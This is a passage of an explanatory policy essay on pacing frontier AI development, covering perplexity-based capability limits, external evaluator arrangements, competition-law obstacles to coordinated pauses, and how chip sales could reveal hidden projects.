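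log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.2

On average, the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its score is lower.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

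OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone could be a successor to the tools that now check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then set another limit and another milestone. Altman supports the plan and has linked it to the Accord's promise to develop common standards. But Pachocki gave no first limit or starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, and the proposal has no members, inspectors or penalties yet.

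Pachocki admits that perplexity has weaknesses as a measure, and Mint's *Explained* lists them. Laboratories use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Reasoning also makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

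A company could also cheat by submitting an older model, so evaluators would need to test every large model the company had trained, including any it hadn't declared. Training the new model on the test data would be a poor way to evade the limit, because it would lower the score and make the model look more advanced.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What a member must show | Who checks | What follows a breach |
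|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI companies by 2024 | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities that it chooses to share | No outside inspector | No announced penalty |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most internal systems, with some exceptions | METR, and others with less access | Critical findings that Anthropic can't veto |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Four outside organisations | Published reports, within agreed limits |
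| White House Accord | Six companies | That its safety controls work | An outside auditor that the company hires, and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| California's proposed register | Auditors, not developers | The auditor's own details | A state agency | The public can report misconduct |
| Pachocki's common limits | Nobody yet | Perplexity and other scores | Undecided | Undecided |

### What competition law allows

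Companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less, which competition law usually forbids. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses. A concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition is unsafe.

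European law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. A pause in AI development would be easier to defend because it might make the public safer, while the carmakers' deal made their products worse for the public. The firms would still need good evidence that the pause was necessary.

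Rivals can also get into trouble by exchanging plans. They can usually share details of a software flaw or a safety test without much risk. Training schedules, chip orders and release dates are much more sensitive because they help competitors coordinate. They are also the facts most likely to reveal a hidden project. A neutral body like METR could reduce the risk by collecting figures from each company and publishing only whether each had stayed within a limit. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has to avoid passing one company's plans to the other.

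If the members of an industry body all refused to sell chips or computing to a company that wouldn't join, they might be organising an illegal boycott. A single supplier can usually refuse on its own. A developer can also slow its own work without asking anyone. Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department could say in a business review letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular agreement, although customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it gives companies a defence if they follow a voluntary agreement set up and supervised by the government. The federal government used this power to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during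 the pandemic in 2020. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety, or a regulator with the necessary authority could set the limit itself, so that companies wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves.

### Speed and reach

Companies can act sooner than legislators. Altman made his promise about evaluators on 12 September 2026, and METR had begun work at Anthropic within 33 days. OpenAI announced its narrower programme 65 days after his promise. An Illinois law requires audits, but not until 2028. Amodei argues that companies should set standards while legislators work, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Voluntary schemes can also show legislators what is practical. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, includes embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI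 development among five principles for legislation.

The speed comes partly from letting companies write their own terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Public pressure may have improved Anthropic's terms, but people can only pressure a company this way if they know it is building frontier AI.

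None of these arrangements would expose the game company. People would ask why if OpenAI refused to join a scheme that all its rivals had joined, but the game company would look like any of the thousands of firms that own AI chips and have no reason to join. Nvidia is the signatory most likely to notice something wrong, because it sells the chips and could see that a game studio had bought 100,000 of them. But reporting on customers isn't part of the Accord, and a salesperson who questioned a $3 billion order might lose it. A law could require chip makers and cloud providers to report their largest customers, whatever those customers claimed to be building, and Nvidia's competitors would then have to ask the same questions.
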